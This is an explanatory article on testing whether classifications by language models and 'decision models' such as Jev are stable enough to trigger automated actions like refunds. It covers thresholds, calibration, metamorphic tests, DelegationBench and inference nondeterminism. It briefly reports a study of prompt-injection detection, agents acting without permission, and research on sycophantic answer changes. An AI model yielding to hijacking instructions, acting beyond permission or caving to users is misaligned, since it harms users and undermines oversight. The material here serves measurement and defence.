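# Testing whether a language model's classification is stable enough to trigger an action

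## How a model's answer becomes an action

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers increasingly use such models as classifiers. Their software gives the model a piece of text and a list of permitted answers, then acts on the model's answer, often without human review. For example, a support system pays a refund, a moderation system blocks a post, or a coding agent deletes a file. A stability test checks whether the model's answer depends only on the facts of the case or also on things that should not matter, such as the order or names of the permitted answers or the phrasing of the question.

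### The parts of the system

The *state* is the material about the case, such as a customer's message, an account record, or the conversation so far. The *question* specifies what the model must decide. The *options* are the permitted answers. Each has a *label*, which is its short name, and usually a *definition*, which explains when it applies. The model assigns a probability to every option, and a rule in ordinary code turns those probabilities into an action.

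*SO-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for models built for this job, writes a request as x = (s, q, C), where s is the state, q is the question and C is the set of options with their descriptions. The model returns a probability p(c | x) for each option c in C. These probabilities add up to one, so raising the probability of one option lowers the combined probability of the others.

The example used throughout is a support message that reads, "I was charged twice this month and would like the second payment back." The software gives the model four options for handling it. The probabilities in this example are invented.

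| Label | Definition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| refund | The customer asks for money back | 0.83 |
| send to billing | The customer has a question about a charge that the billing team must look into | 0.13 |
| send to technical support | The customer reports that the product does not work | 0.01 |
| no action | The message needs no response | 0.03 |

The software pays a refund when the probability of "refund" reaches 0.8, a *threshold* that reflects how bad a wrong payment is compared with a needless delay. It pays at 0.83 but would not pay at 0.79, even though "refund" would still be the most probable option by a wide margin. A small shift in probability can therefore change the software's action without changing the model's choice.

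### A label written as text

In the simplest arrangement, a language model writes the label and a program reads it. OpenAI's *Working with evals*, a page of its developer documentation, gives example instructions for sorting a support ticket into "Hardware", "Software" or "Other", with the model to reply with just one of those words.

In the refund system, the software would receive the word "refund" with no number to compare with 0.8. A model can write that word whether it gives a refund a probability of 51% or 99%. A developer can ask for a percentage alongside the label, but Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, an independent practical guide, warns that percentages written out by language models are notoriously unreliable.

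The other way to get a number is to send the same message many times and count the answers. Roitman calculates how many calls this takes from the sampling error of a proportion. Estimating a share p to within ±ε with 95% confidence takes about N = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / ε² calls. In the worst case, p = 0.5, that means 97 calls for a precision of ±0.10 and 9,604 for ±0.01. At p = 0.8, 246 calls narrow the range only to between 0.75 and 0.85. The calculation assumes that the service draws its words at random; with that randomness switched off, repeated calls are of little use. The count measures how often the model writes "refund", which may differ from how often a refund is right.

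Text has the advantage that the model can work through the case before it answers. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), a review of the first studies of the newer models described below, cites earlier findings that requiring a model to give only its answer can lower performance on tasks that benefit from intermediate steps.

### Probabilities read from next-token scores

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. A developer with access to the scores can read the answer from them without having the model generate any text.

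Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, did this with two open-weight models, that is, models whose parameters anyone can download: Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B. They gave each option a code that forms a single token (A, B, C and so on), told the model to reply with the code only, and read the probabilities at the point where the reply would begin. They then discarded every token that was not a code and rescaled the rest:

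p(option k) = P(code k) / [P(code 1) + … + P(code K)]

The rescaled figure no longer shows how much probability lay outside the list. Suppose the model gives 0.40 to the code for "refund", 0.10 to the other three codes together, and the remaining 0.50 to words that would begin an ordinary sentence. Rescaling raises "refund" to 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80, and the software pays, although the model gave that code less than an even chance. Deußer and colleagues found little probability outside the valid codes in their tests. The median share on valid codes was 0.997 for Qwen and 1.000 for Gemma, and for 99% of questions it was at least 0.93. That is reassuring for those two models with those prompts, but a tester working with another model should record the discarded share too, which is just as easy to do.

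The method also uses only the first token. Tang and Zheng cite research on instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow requests) in which the option with the highest first-token probability was not always the answer the model then wrote.

### Decision models

A *decision model* returns probabilities over the caller's options instead of text. It accepts a new list of options with every request, unlike a conventional classifier, which learns a fixed set of categories in training. TypeSafe AI, a San Francisco company, brought the format to wide attention when it released Jev in early access on 15 September 2026. TypeSafe calls Jev a "System One" model, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. Tang and Zheng trace nearly every component to older work and consider the packaging the main novelty. They found 28 papers on such models posted between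 19 and 24 September.

Jev answers three main kinds of question. A Noul is a yes/no question, for which Jev returns the probability of yes. The name is short for Bernoulli, according to TypeSafe's chief executive (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*). A Choice selects from up to 255 options, and a Score places the state on an ordered scale of two to ten described levels. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) gives a Choice similar to the refund example. The state is a complaint that an app crashes on startup, and Jev returns 0.03 for billing, 0.95 for technical and 0.02 for delivery.

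The refund system uses a Choice, in which "refund" shares probability with the other listed options. Its developer could instead ask a Noul, "Is the customer asking for a refund?", which doesn't list those other options. The two designs can give different probabilities for the same message, so a threshold set for one does not carry over to the other.

Along with the probabilities, a Choice returns the most probable option and a "confidence", which is easy to mistake for a probability. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes confidence as 0 when the options split evenly and 1 when a single option has all the probability. Deußer and colleagues give the formula from Jev's documentation as (K × p_max − 1) / (K − 1), where K is the number of options and p_max the highest probability. A top probability of 0.80 yields a confidence of 0.73 with four options, but 0.60 with two. If a developer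 sets the refund threshold on confidence, the probability needed to trigger a refund therefore changes whenever options are added or removed. The rule must also check which option is most probable, since confidence can be just as high when that option is "send to billing".

Tang and Zheng note that the probabilities are rounded to two decimals. In the refund example, an increase of 0.01, from 0.79 to 0.80, is enough to trigger the refund.

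TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, weights or training data, so a tester sees little besides its answers. A language model's explanation of its own answer may be wrong, but Jev gives no explanation at all. Willison finds this uncomfortable because if Jev marks a message as spam, nothing in the reply shows which part of the message led to that answer. Testers have to rely on experiment, and he points out that hundreds or thousands of trial requests cost only a few cents.

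OpenAI followed quickly with its Decisions API, which entered limited preview on 29 September, public beta on 6 October and general availability on 22 October, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026). The service runs on GPT-6 Luna and offers nearly the same question types under the names predicate, choice and score. In some tasks it cut response times from 1–3 seconds to 100–180 milliseconds, according to UA.News' *OpenAI opens Decisions API to all customers*, which relays a TechCrunch interview with the head of OpenAI's API.

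Open-weight models appeared even sooner, the first within a week of Jev. *Decision 1.0* (2026) introduced six models with the same three question types as Jev, and the infrastructure company Cloudflare built one named Clef. By October, a community index listed more than 170 decision models, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found six open models within sampling error of Jev's 88.3% accuracy on tasks that involve judging other models' answers.

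These open models show that a decision model can be a language model. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) found that ordinary open language models performed comparably to Jev without further training, using their next-token scores for the answer letters. Rastogi's *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) describes a decision model, Nimble, whose probabilities are the same kind of scores, taken from a language model tuned for the task. Rastogi also trained five components that turn a model's internal state into option probabilities, all on the same base model and data, and their accuracy on familiar tasks ranged only from 81.3% to 82.0%. However, accuracy figures like these are measured on one version of each request, and two models with equal scores may react quite differently when someone rewrites it.

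### What the makers promise and what they leave to the developer

TypeSafe's central claim concerns *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a profile that summarises the company's documentation, TypeSafe's training method aims for answers with a probability of 80% to be correct about 80% of the time. Calibration describes large groups of answers. Even if the refund system were perfectly calibrated, one in five of the payments made at 0.80 would be wrong. A single message could also receive 0.83 under one phrasing and 0.74 under another, because the answers under each phrasing could match their own frequencies on average.

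OpenAI, by contrast, reconfigured Luna for speed and cost instead of building a specially calibrated model, and it intends to add specialised training later, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI открыла новый API*, which again cites TechCrunch. A developer who moves from one service to the other has no reason to assume that a score of 0.8 means the same in both.

The developer sets the rule that turns a model's answer into an action. TypeSafe's documentation, as AI Engineer summarises it, suggests that developers test Jev on their own data to set thresholds for human review. In a refund example by TypeSafe's Allie Laabs, Jev only estimates how likely it is that the customer wants a refund. Ordinary code determines whether the customer qualifies, and for how much. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* likewise describes Jev as supplying the answer and the developer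 as responsible for acting on it.

A model can rank inputs well and still trigger the wrong action if the threshold is poorly chosen. Deußer and colleagues gave Jev 116 prompts, some of which contained hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI system. Jev gave a randomly picked attack a higher probability than a randomly picked harmless prompt about 98% of the time. Yet at a threshold of 0.5 it caught only half of the attacks, because many of them scored higher than the harmless prompts but below 0.5.

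### The decision surface

The *decision surface* is the function from everything in a request to the action that follows. "Everything" includes the evidence, the question, the options, their wording and order, the model version and the threshold. For the refund system, with model version v and threshold τ:

action = pay, if p_v(refund | s, q, C) ≥ τ; otherwise do not pay

Here s, q and C stand for the exact text that the software sends, including the order of the options. *Evidence* is the part of the input that bears on which option is right. *Presentation* is everything in the request that can change without changing which option is right. In the example, the double charge and the customer's wish to get the money back are evidence, while the greeting and the position of "refund" in the list are presentation. A tester cannot treat the whole state as evidence and everything else as presentation,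 because the state can contain both and changing a definition can change the right answer. For example, if "asks for money back" becomes "asks for money back within 30 days", the right answer changes for some customers.

Ideally the action would depend only on the evidence, not on how it is presented, but this isn't guaranteed. Rastogi notes that the design of the first two generations of the Decision models makes their scores depend on the order of the options. Other questions in the same request can also affect an answer. TypeSafe states that Jev evaluates each question "in parallel and in isolation against the same state", whereas Clef reads all the questions together, so each can affect the answers to the others. If the refund software also asks whether the customer is angry, that question can affect Clef's answer about the refund but, if TypeSafe's description is right, not Jev's.

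Answer labels can unintentionally interfere with a question. Deußer and colleagues at first numbered the answers to multiple-choice questions, but switched to letters after the label "36" turned up in a question about which element has atomic number 36.

The caller also doesn't fully control how the request is presented, because software between the caller and the model rewrites it. In the prompt format that Rastogi adopts from Clef, the options of a Choice are sorted by their identifiers, regardless of the order the caller intended. With the identifiers "billing", "no_action", "refund" and "technical_support", the refund option comes third. Renaming it "approve_refund" moves it to first place, so a tester who sees the probability change cannot tell whether the new name or the new position caused it.

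## Which changes should leave the decision alone

Before changing a request, a tester has to decide how the change should affect the model's answer. The answer should stay the same if the tester only reorders the options. Reversing the decisive fact should change it. Adding an option may move the probabilities, but only in a prescribed way.

### Three kinds of test

A *sameness test* changes only the presentation. When "refund" moves from first place in the list to last, it should remain the most probable option. Its probability should also stay at or near 0.83, because the software acts on that number.

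A *change test* alters the evidence so that a different option becomes correct. Suppose the customer now writes, "I was charged twice this month, but you have already returned the second payment, thanks." The model should choose "no action", and the software should not issue another refund.

A *ratio test* adds an option and compares the old options with each other. Suppose the developer adds "send to complaints" and it takes a probability of 0.10. The four original options should share the remaining 0.90 in their old proportions, so "refund" falls to 0.747 and "send to billing" to 0.117. For any two original options i and j, with p′ for the new probabilities:

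p′(i) / p′(j) = p(i) / p(j)

"Refund" is still 6.4 times as probable as "send to billing", so the model passes the test for what decision theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. But the probability of "refund" is now 0.747, which is below the threshold of 0.8, so the software no longer pays. A *flip* is a change in the chosen option or in the action when the evidence is unchanged. Because the action can flip even when the model passes the test, a tester should record flips of the action separately from the test result.

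### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers developed this approach for programs whose output is hard to check. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed deriving new test inputs from old ones and checking whether the outputs are consistent with each other. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path through a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a path is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. If the program returns 34 in one direction and 31 in the other, the tester can tell it is faulty without knowing the true distance.

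Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, apply the same idea to language models. A *metamorphic relation* is a rule that if two inputs stand in one relation, their outputs must stand in another:

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

For a paraphrase test, the input relation Rᵢ is "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁" and the output relation Rₒ is "the two answers are equal". In one test, GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. It answered "neutral" to the original and "entailment" to a paraphrase, so at least one answer was wrong.

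Such tests therefore need no correct label for each case. The developer of the refund system could take 10,000 old, unlabeled messages, send each one to the model twice with the options in a different order, and count every disagreement between the two answers as a fault.

Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers, most of which require the answer either to stay the same or to differ after the input changes. They implemented 36 and ran about 560,000 tests on three models, which violated the relations 18% of the time on average. The rate for individual relations reached 80%, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview from the same research group. Tests with correct labels still found more faults than the relations did. Cho and colleagues changed only the text that the model had to process, so the 18% does not cover rewording the instructions.

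### Invariance and directional tests in CheckList

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted metamorphic testing to language classifiers in a method and software tool called CheckList. Their *invariance test* is a sameness test, which checks that the output stays the same after a change that should not affect it. Their *directional expectation test* covers any change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make a model rate the tweet as more positive. A third type, the *minimum functionality test*, uses simple cases with known answers, so unlike the other two, it needs labels.

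They tried the method on commercial services that rate the sentiment of a text. Google's service failed 20.8% of tests that replaced one place name with another, and its sentiment score rose noticeably in 34.6% of tests that added a negative phrase. Those models are long out of date, but the method also helped a Microsoft team find many previously unknown bugs in about five hours, even though the team already tested its service extensively.

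Ribeiro and colleagues counted an invariance failure only if the prediction changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1. By that rule, a model passes when its probability for "refund" drops from 0.83 to 0.79, even if the drop crosses the software's threshold and stops the payment. A developer who uses this test should therefore compare the actions as well as the predictions.

### A model that always gives the same answer

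A model that always answers "no action" passes every sameness test, because its answer stays the same when the developer reorders the options or rephrases the question. But it also never pays a customer who is owed money. Ribeiro and colleagues make a similar point about fairness, noting that the commercial models that passed their simple checks could still be unfair, though not unfair enough to fail those checks.

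A model that always gives the same answer passes every test in which the answer should stay the same. Each of these tests therefore needs a matching test, built from the same case, in which the answer must change. The matching test is not enough alone, because a model that picks at random among four options gives two different answers three times out of four. The matching test should also specify the new answer. A model that chooses "no action" for a customer who was charged twice and "refund" for one who has already been repaid has changed its answer, but it is wrong both times.

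In *The Right Fact, the Wrong Decision*, Pan and Chen (2026) present a benchmark of paired scientific decisions and specify in advance whether the answer must change or stay the same within each pair. In their example, two laboratory notebooks both report p = 0.03, which usually counts as statistically significant. One researcher fixed the outcome and sample size in advance, so the result can support a confirmatory claim. The other inspected twenty outcomes and stopped when one reached significance, so the result is only exploratory. A model that answers "confirmed" both times is right about the first notebook, possibly only because it tends to give that answer. It scores 50% if each case is scored separately, but zero if credit requires both answers in the pair to be right.

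### When it is unclear what should stay the same

Whether a change affects only presentation can depend on the case. Suppose the state includes the company's policy, "Staff must refund a double charge", and a paraphrase turns "must" into "should", which allows exceptions. For a customer with one ordinary double charge, "refund" is right under both wordings. For a customer who has reported five double charges this year, "should" might justify sending the claim to billing instead. The tester can use the paraphrase in a sameness test for the first customer but not for the second.

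When a tester reverses a rating scale, the model should still choose the same description, even though the number attached to it may change. For example, if a severity scale runs from 1, "cosmetic fault", to 5, "service down for everyone", reversing and renumbering it turns level k into level 6 − k, so a fault at level 4 moves to level 2. A test that required the same number would fail a correct model and pass one that always answers 4. The action rule must change too, so software that escalated at level 4 or above must now escalate at level 2 or below.

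A customer's name doesn't affect whether the customer wants a refund, but it can matter in a fraud check, where the name on the account should match the name on the card. CheckList tests both situations with models that judge whether two questions are duplicates. Replacing a person's name in both questions should leave the verdict unchanged, but replacing it in only one means the questions are no longer duplicates. BERT and RoBERTa failed 11.8% and 9.4% of the tests that changed the name in both questions, and 35.1% and 30.1% of those that changed it in only one.

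The fraud check can use the same pair of tests. Replacing the name everywhere should not change the answer, and this test would also expose a model that treats foreign-sounding names as suspicious. If the name is replaced only on the card, the model should assign a higher probability to fraud. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) also warns against treating invariance as the default, since some tasks require a model to treat groups differently.

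### Checking equivalence before the test

If a paraphrase changes the right answer, a test that expects the same answer for both wordings penalises a model for being correct. Cho and colleagues manually reviewed 937 reported violations and traced most of the false alarms to the limits of this kind of testing on natural language. It is better for people to check the pairs before testing the model, because after a failure it is too easy to argue that the two wordings never meant the same thing.

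Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, had a language model write five paraphrases of each of 200 opinion questions. One of the two authors reviewed all 1,000 and adjusted about 7%. With a single reviewer, they could not measure whether other people would agree, and some of the approved paraphrases are doubtful. For example, the model paraphrased "Do you believe higher education should be provided at no cost to students?" as "Would it be fair to make university education accessible without financial burden?" Someone who favours low fees and generous loans could answer no to the original and yes to the paraphrase.

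In a stricter check, several raters who do not know the model's answers would each choose the right option for each version separately. The pair would enter the test only if the choices matched. This fits the definition of presentation better than asking whether the two versions mean the same thing, because a small difference in meaning is harmless if the right option stays the same.

Poor paraphrases can also hide real effects. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends comparing a targeted change, such as a person's gender, with a paraphrase that alters the same proportion of the text. Otherwise the tester may mistake a model's general sensitivity to wording for a reaction to gender. On one medical dataset, only 5 of 120 tests reached statistical significance after this comparison. But paraphrases that change the meaning make the model look more sensitive to wording than it is, which makes a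 real effect of gender harder to detect.

### DelegationBench

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) applies paired tests to an AI agent's decision whether to act or to check with the user first. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model must choose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. In one scenario, a user wants generated files cleaned out of a downloads folder. The model can reasonably move a thumbnail to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, but it may need permission to delete the thumbnail permanently.

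The core of the benchmark is 48 matched pairs, twelve for each of four features: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo it, and whether other people will see the result. Ten models from the GPT-5.6, GPT-OSS, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families each judged every scenario five times, giving 7,800 answers. Three computer-science students labelled the scenarios, and at least two of them chose the same label for 149.

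The models matched the students' majority label between 50.6% and 73.4% of the time. Always choosing to act would have scored 46.3%, and always asking for permission 47.7%, only slightly below the weakest model. After seeing the benchmark, Pochampally also wrote a simple keyword rule. It selects asking for a fact if the text contains one of 15 phrases, asking for permission if one of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction, and acting otherwise. The rule matched the students' label 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models, and kept its decision on 15 of 16 paraphrases. Those two results would have made it look like one of the better models, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs, while the models moved in the intended direction in 22 to 34 of them.

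However, a model's reaction to a changed feature can be wrong. When the user had not requested the action, every model acted 78 to 100 percentage points less often, yet a majority of the students still favoured acting in 8 of those 12 cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which agreed with the students most often, did not react to higher stakes in any of the 12 pairs. This may not be a serious failure, because the students' answers hardly changed either. They favoured acting in only 10% of the low-stakes versions and none of the high-stakes ones.

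Of the 24 pairs that varied stakes or reversibility, 13 also changed something they should not have, such as whether the task could succeed. Excluding those 13 reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's response to higher stakes from 41.7 points to 12.0 and increased Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.0 to 100. Pairs that test a change evidently need to be checked as carefully as paraphrases.

A separate set of 24 scenarios combines a sameness test and a change test. The scenarios form six families of four, and each family independently varies how risky the wording sounds and how consequential the action is. One family pairs "permanently delete" or "remove" with either a disposable cache file or a thesis. A model that reacts to the file and not the word should change its decision only when the file changes. The table shows the average effect of each factor on how often the ten models acted, in percentage points.

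| Family | Risky-sounding word | Consequential context |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar change | +5 | −33 |
| Code change | +6 | −94 |
| Email | +1 | −1 |
| File cleanup | +2 | −28 |
| Purchase | +10 | −10 |
| Social media post | +7 | −11 |

If risky words alone made models cautious, the middle column would be negative. Pochampally concludes that the models do not share this simple shortcut. But the evidence is thin. Each family had only four scenarios, and for emails and purchases the context had no more effect than the word. The averages also hide differences between models, and some models reacted to the words in the opposite direction.

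The question's format affected some models much more than others. Pochampally gave models 48 scenarios in five equivalent formats, including one with the options in a balanced order and one phrased like a policy. Compared with the original format, Claude Opus 4.8's rate of acting shifted by at most 4.2 points, while GPT-OSS-20B's shifted by as much as 52.5.

When the models carried out the same 48 tasks with simulated tools, all ten asked the user less often than their judgments suggested. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The tool version also hid the proposed action and used a different response format, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Still, a developer whose agent acts through tools should test it with tools.

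An explicit rule removes much of the difficulty. Pochampally gave three models written policies, such as one that lets an agent move a meeting if all attendees are employees, unless the slot is protected. Code can compute the right decision for every combination of those facts, so nobody has to label the cases. The models' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cases where the model should act and cases where it should ask, was 97.3% to 100%. In a further test with paraphrased facts, it was 97.0% to 98.8%, although no human raters had checked the paraphrases.

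In the main study, the models gave a paraphrase the same decision as its original in 81.3% to 100% of comparisons, and the students did so in 83.3%. Decisions can also change when the wording stays the same. Qwen 3.6 27B matched its original decision in 83.8% of paraphrase comparisons, but across the whole benchmark its answers to two identical requests agreed only 73.7% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 87.5% and 95.8%. Rewording may have made Sonnet less consistent, but there is no sign that it did the same to Qwen. The comparison is rough because there were only 16 paraphrases, while the repeat figures cover all 156 scenarios.

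## Sending the identical request again

Suppose the developer of the refund system sends 1,000 messages, moves "refund" to the end of the list, sends them again and finds that 60 decisions have changed. The new order may have caused all 60 changes, or some or all of them might have occurred even if the developer had sent the original requests twice. In DelegationBench, Qwen 3.6 27B gave different answers more often when a request was repeated exactly than when it was paraphrased. The first test should therefore be an exact repeat, with the same text, settings and model version.

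### Why identical requests get different answers

The best-known cause is *sampling*. A language model usually draws each token at random, according to the token probabilities. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest token. The software divides each token's score y by T before applying softmax:

p(i) = exp(yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T)

If each label in the refund example is a single token, a temperature of 1 leaves the probability of "refund" at 0.83, so about 17 calls in 100 return another label. A temperature of 0.5 raises that probability to 0.97. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

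Setting a model's temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the model's scores can still differ between calls. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

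Adding the same numbers in the same order always gives the same total, so rounding alone doesn't explain the variation. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got identical results. The order changes because of *batching*. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the group depends on how busy the server is. The software splits up the sums in whatever way is fastest for that size. The refund message can therefore get slightly different scores at noon and at midnight. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the scores are affected by how the server groups the work, not by the content of the other requests. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) cautions that different answers at temperature zero do not necessarily mean the service is still drawing tokens at random.

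Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses matched. A classifier that writes a one-word label has far fewer chances to diverge than a model that reasons at length before giving its label.

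*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) found that batching changed a small Qwen model's top token only when the top two tokens were almost tied. Of 32,640 next-token predictions, 62 (0.19%) changed when the model ran texts in a batch of 32 instead of alone. In each case, the top two tokens' scores differed by less than 0.05, which means a split of at most about 51 to 49 between them. The researchers also ran every text alone a second time, a check they call "not optional". No prediction changed, so they could attribute all 62 changes to batching.

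They also found that the effect could disappear at certain input lengths. With texts of 512 tokens, batching made no difference at any batch size they tried. With 384 tokens, it made no difference in batches of 32 but slightly shifted more than half of the predictions in batches of 8 or 16. A developer who repeats messages of only one length could wrongly conclude that the model is perfectly repeatable.

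Like batching, reusing earlier work can change the order of a server's sums. Servers often store their work on the beginning of a text and reuse it for later requests that begin the same way, which changes how many tokens they compute in one pass. A repeat test is especially likely to trigger this reuse because its requests are identical. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates the effect of reuse from that of batching by sending every request alone.

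Large services also spread requests over many machines, and Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different processor or software version can change a result. Some models send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that tiny numerical differences can affect that choice.

A provider may also update the model or its software without changing the model name that developers call. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and provides a "system_fingerprint" field to help developers track such changes. A tester should store that value with every answer and send some of the repeats days or weeks apart, since an update is unlikely to happen between two calls made in the same minute.

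### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Adding numbers in a fixed order is slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 with the first repeatable version and 42 after an improvement. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes how the approach became part of SGLang, a program for running language models. *LLM-42* describes a different method, which keeps the fast calculation and checks its tokens against a repeatable one. The paper argues that safety audits and regression tests need exact repeatability, but that enforcing it for every request is excessive.

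Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained the model to leave a wider gap between its top two scores. On a set of mathematics problems, this reduced token flips by 35% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones eliminated the flips in their test of 32,640 predictions, but took about twice the memory and computation.

A developer who calls a hosted model usually can't use any of these remedies. Even with them, a near-tie would be just as doubtful, because the message would get the same answer every time but a trivial change to the request could still reverse it.

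### Measurements from 2024 and 2026

*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on eight multiple-choice tasks. The study ran each task ten times with the temperature at zero and the random seed fixed, both with and without worked examples in the prompt. A model's accuracy on the same task varied by up to 15 percentage points between runs. For four of the models and five of the tasks, the table gives the percentage of questions that received the same answer in all ten runs when the prompt included worked examples.

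| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 96.4 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 84.8 |
| Logical deduction | 84.4 | 99.6 | 97.2 | 74.8 |
| European history | 94.5 | 81.2 | 73.3 | 55.2 |
| Professional accounting | 91.1 | 66.7 | 69.5 | 23.4 |
| College mathematics | 89.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 7.0 |

These models are long out of date, but the table shows why a repeat rate from one task is a poor guide to the rate on another. The wording varied even more than the answers. GPT-4o did not give the same text ten times for any college mathematics question, which matters if a program has to find the label in the text. Longer outputs also tended to be less stable. When Atil and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, its answers were fully repeatable. That suggests the serving software caused much of the variation,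 although they could not check this for the hosted models.

Huang and Zhang (2026) provide more recent figures in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, a study of whether models give way when a user disagrees. Before introducing any disagreement, they had eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge 240 short moral stories as "wrong" or "acceptable", 33 times each. All 33 answers matched for 82.7% of story-model pairs. The requests weren't all identical, since 21 listed the two answers in one order and 12 in the other. This difference could have caused some of the variation, as could sampling, because the services used their default temperatures. The figure can't be compared directly with the older ones, but it suggests that much of the variation is concentrated in a minority of cases.

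A model that gives the same answer on every test call may still give a different one later. If it gives a minority answer with probability q, the chance of seeing none in 21 independent calls is (1 − q)²¹. This chance is 5% when q = 0.13, so 21 matching answers are still compatible with a different answer in about one call out of eight. Lowering this upper limit on q to 1% would take 299 matching calls.

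Huang and Zhang also sent the same prompts again a month later and found a statistically significant difference in only 2 of 41 comparisons, about what chance would produce. However, when they sent byte-identical requests to Gemini 3.5 Flash again, one result, its reaction to a user who confidently disagreed, shifted by 29 percentage points. An unannounced update could explain the shift, but so could other changes in the service. GPT-6 Astra gave matching answers in all 168 comparisons of identical transcripts.

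### Repeat flip rate and excess flip rate

The *repeat flip rate* is the share of cases that receive at least two different decisions when the developer sends the identical request more than once. It rises with the number of calls. If each call independently has a 5% chance of departing from the model's usual answer, the chance of at least one departure in n calls is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Calls | Chance of at least one departure |
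|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

The formula assumes that the calls are independent, meaning that a departure in one doesn't change the chance of a departure in another. Calls sent in the same second may reach the same busy server, and departures can then cluster. The formula also assumes that every message has the same 5% chance of a departure on each call. If one message in five has a 25% chance and the others have none, the average is still 5%, but only about 20% of messages will show a departure in 20 calls.

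The same arithmetic applies to a chain of decisions. Atil and colleagues describe a dialogue system with four classifiers, each 95% stable. All four return their usual outputs in only 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of conversations. Some benchmarks apply the same calculation to success rates and report pass^k, the chance of succeeding in all of k attempts.

The *excess flip rate* is the flip rate under a change minus the repeat flip rate at the same number of calls:

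excess flip rate = flip rate under the change − repeat flip rate

In the opening example, reordering changed 60 of 1,000 decisions, or 6%. If an exact repeat changes 45, the excess flip rate is 1.5 percentage points. Both tests must use the same number of calls, because each extra call is another chance to disagree. If each call has a 5% chance of departing from the usual answer, eight identical calls would produce a disagreement in about 34% of cases. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared eight presentations in varying orders with eight in the original order.

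Huang and Zhang make a similar subtraction. They ask a model for its final answer again, once after a user objects and once without the objection. On the longest arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without any objection. A tester who left out that control would have attributed those changes to the objection too.

A change can affect the model's choices even when the excess flip rate is zero. Suppose the model chooses "refund" for a difficult message in half of all calls, and reordering raises that to 90%. Two calls in the original order disagree half the time, and so does a pair with one call in each order, since 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. The excess is zero even though the model chooses "refund" far more often after reordering. To detect such a change, the tester should send both versions many times and compare how often the model chooses each option.

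### Repeating the choice, the probability and the action

Suppose five identical requests give "refund" probabilities of 0.83, 0.81, 0.79, 0.82 and 0.80. "Refund" is the top choice every time, but the probability varies by 0.04, and the software pays only four times out of five because 0.79 is below its threshold. The choice can also change without affecting payment. If "refund" and "send to billing" alternate as the top choice, with the higher probability at 0.51 and the lower at 0.48, the software never pays. A tester should therefore record the choice, the probability and whether the software pays.

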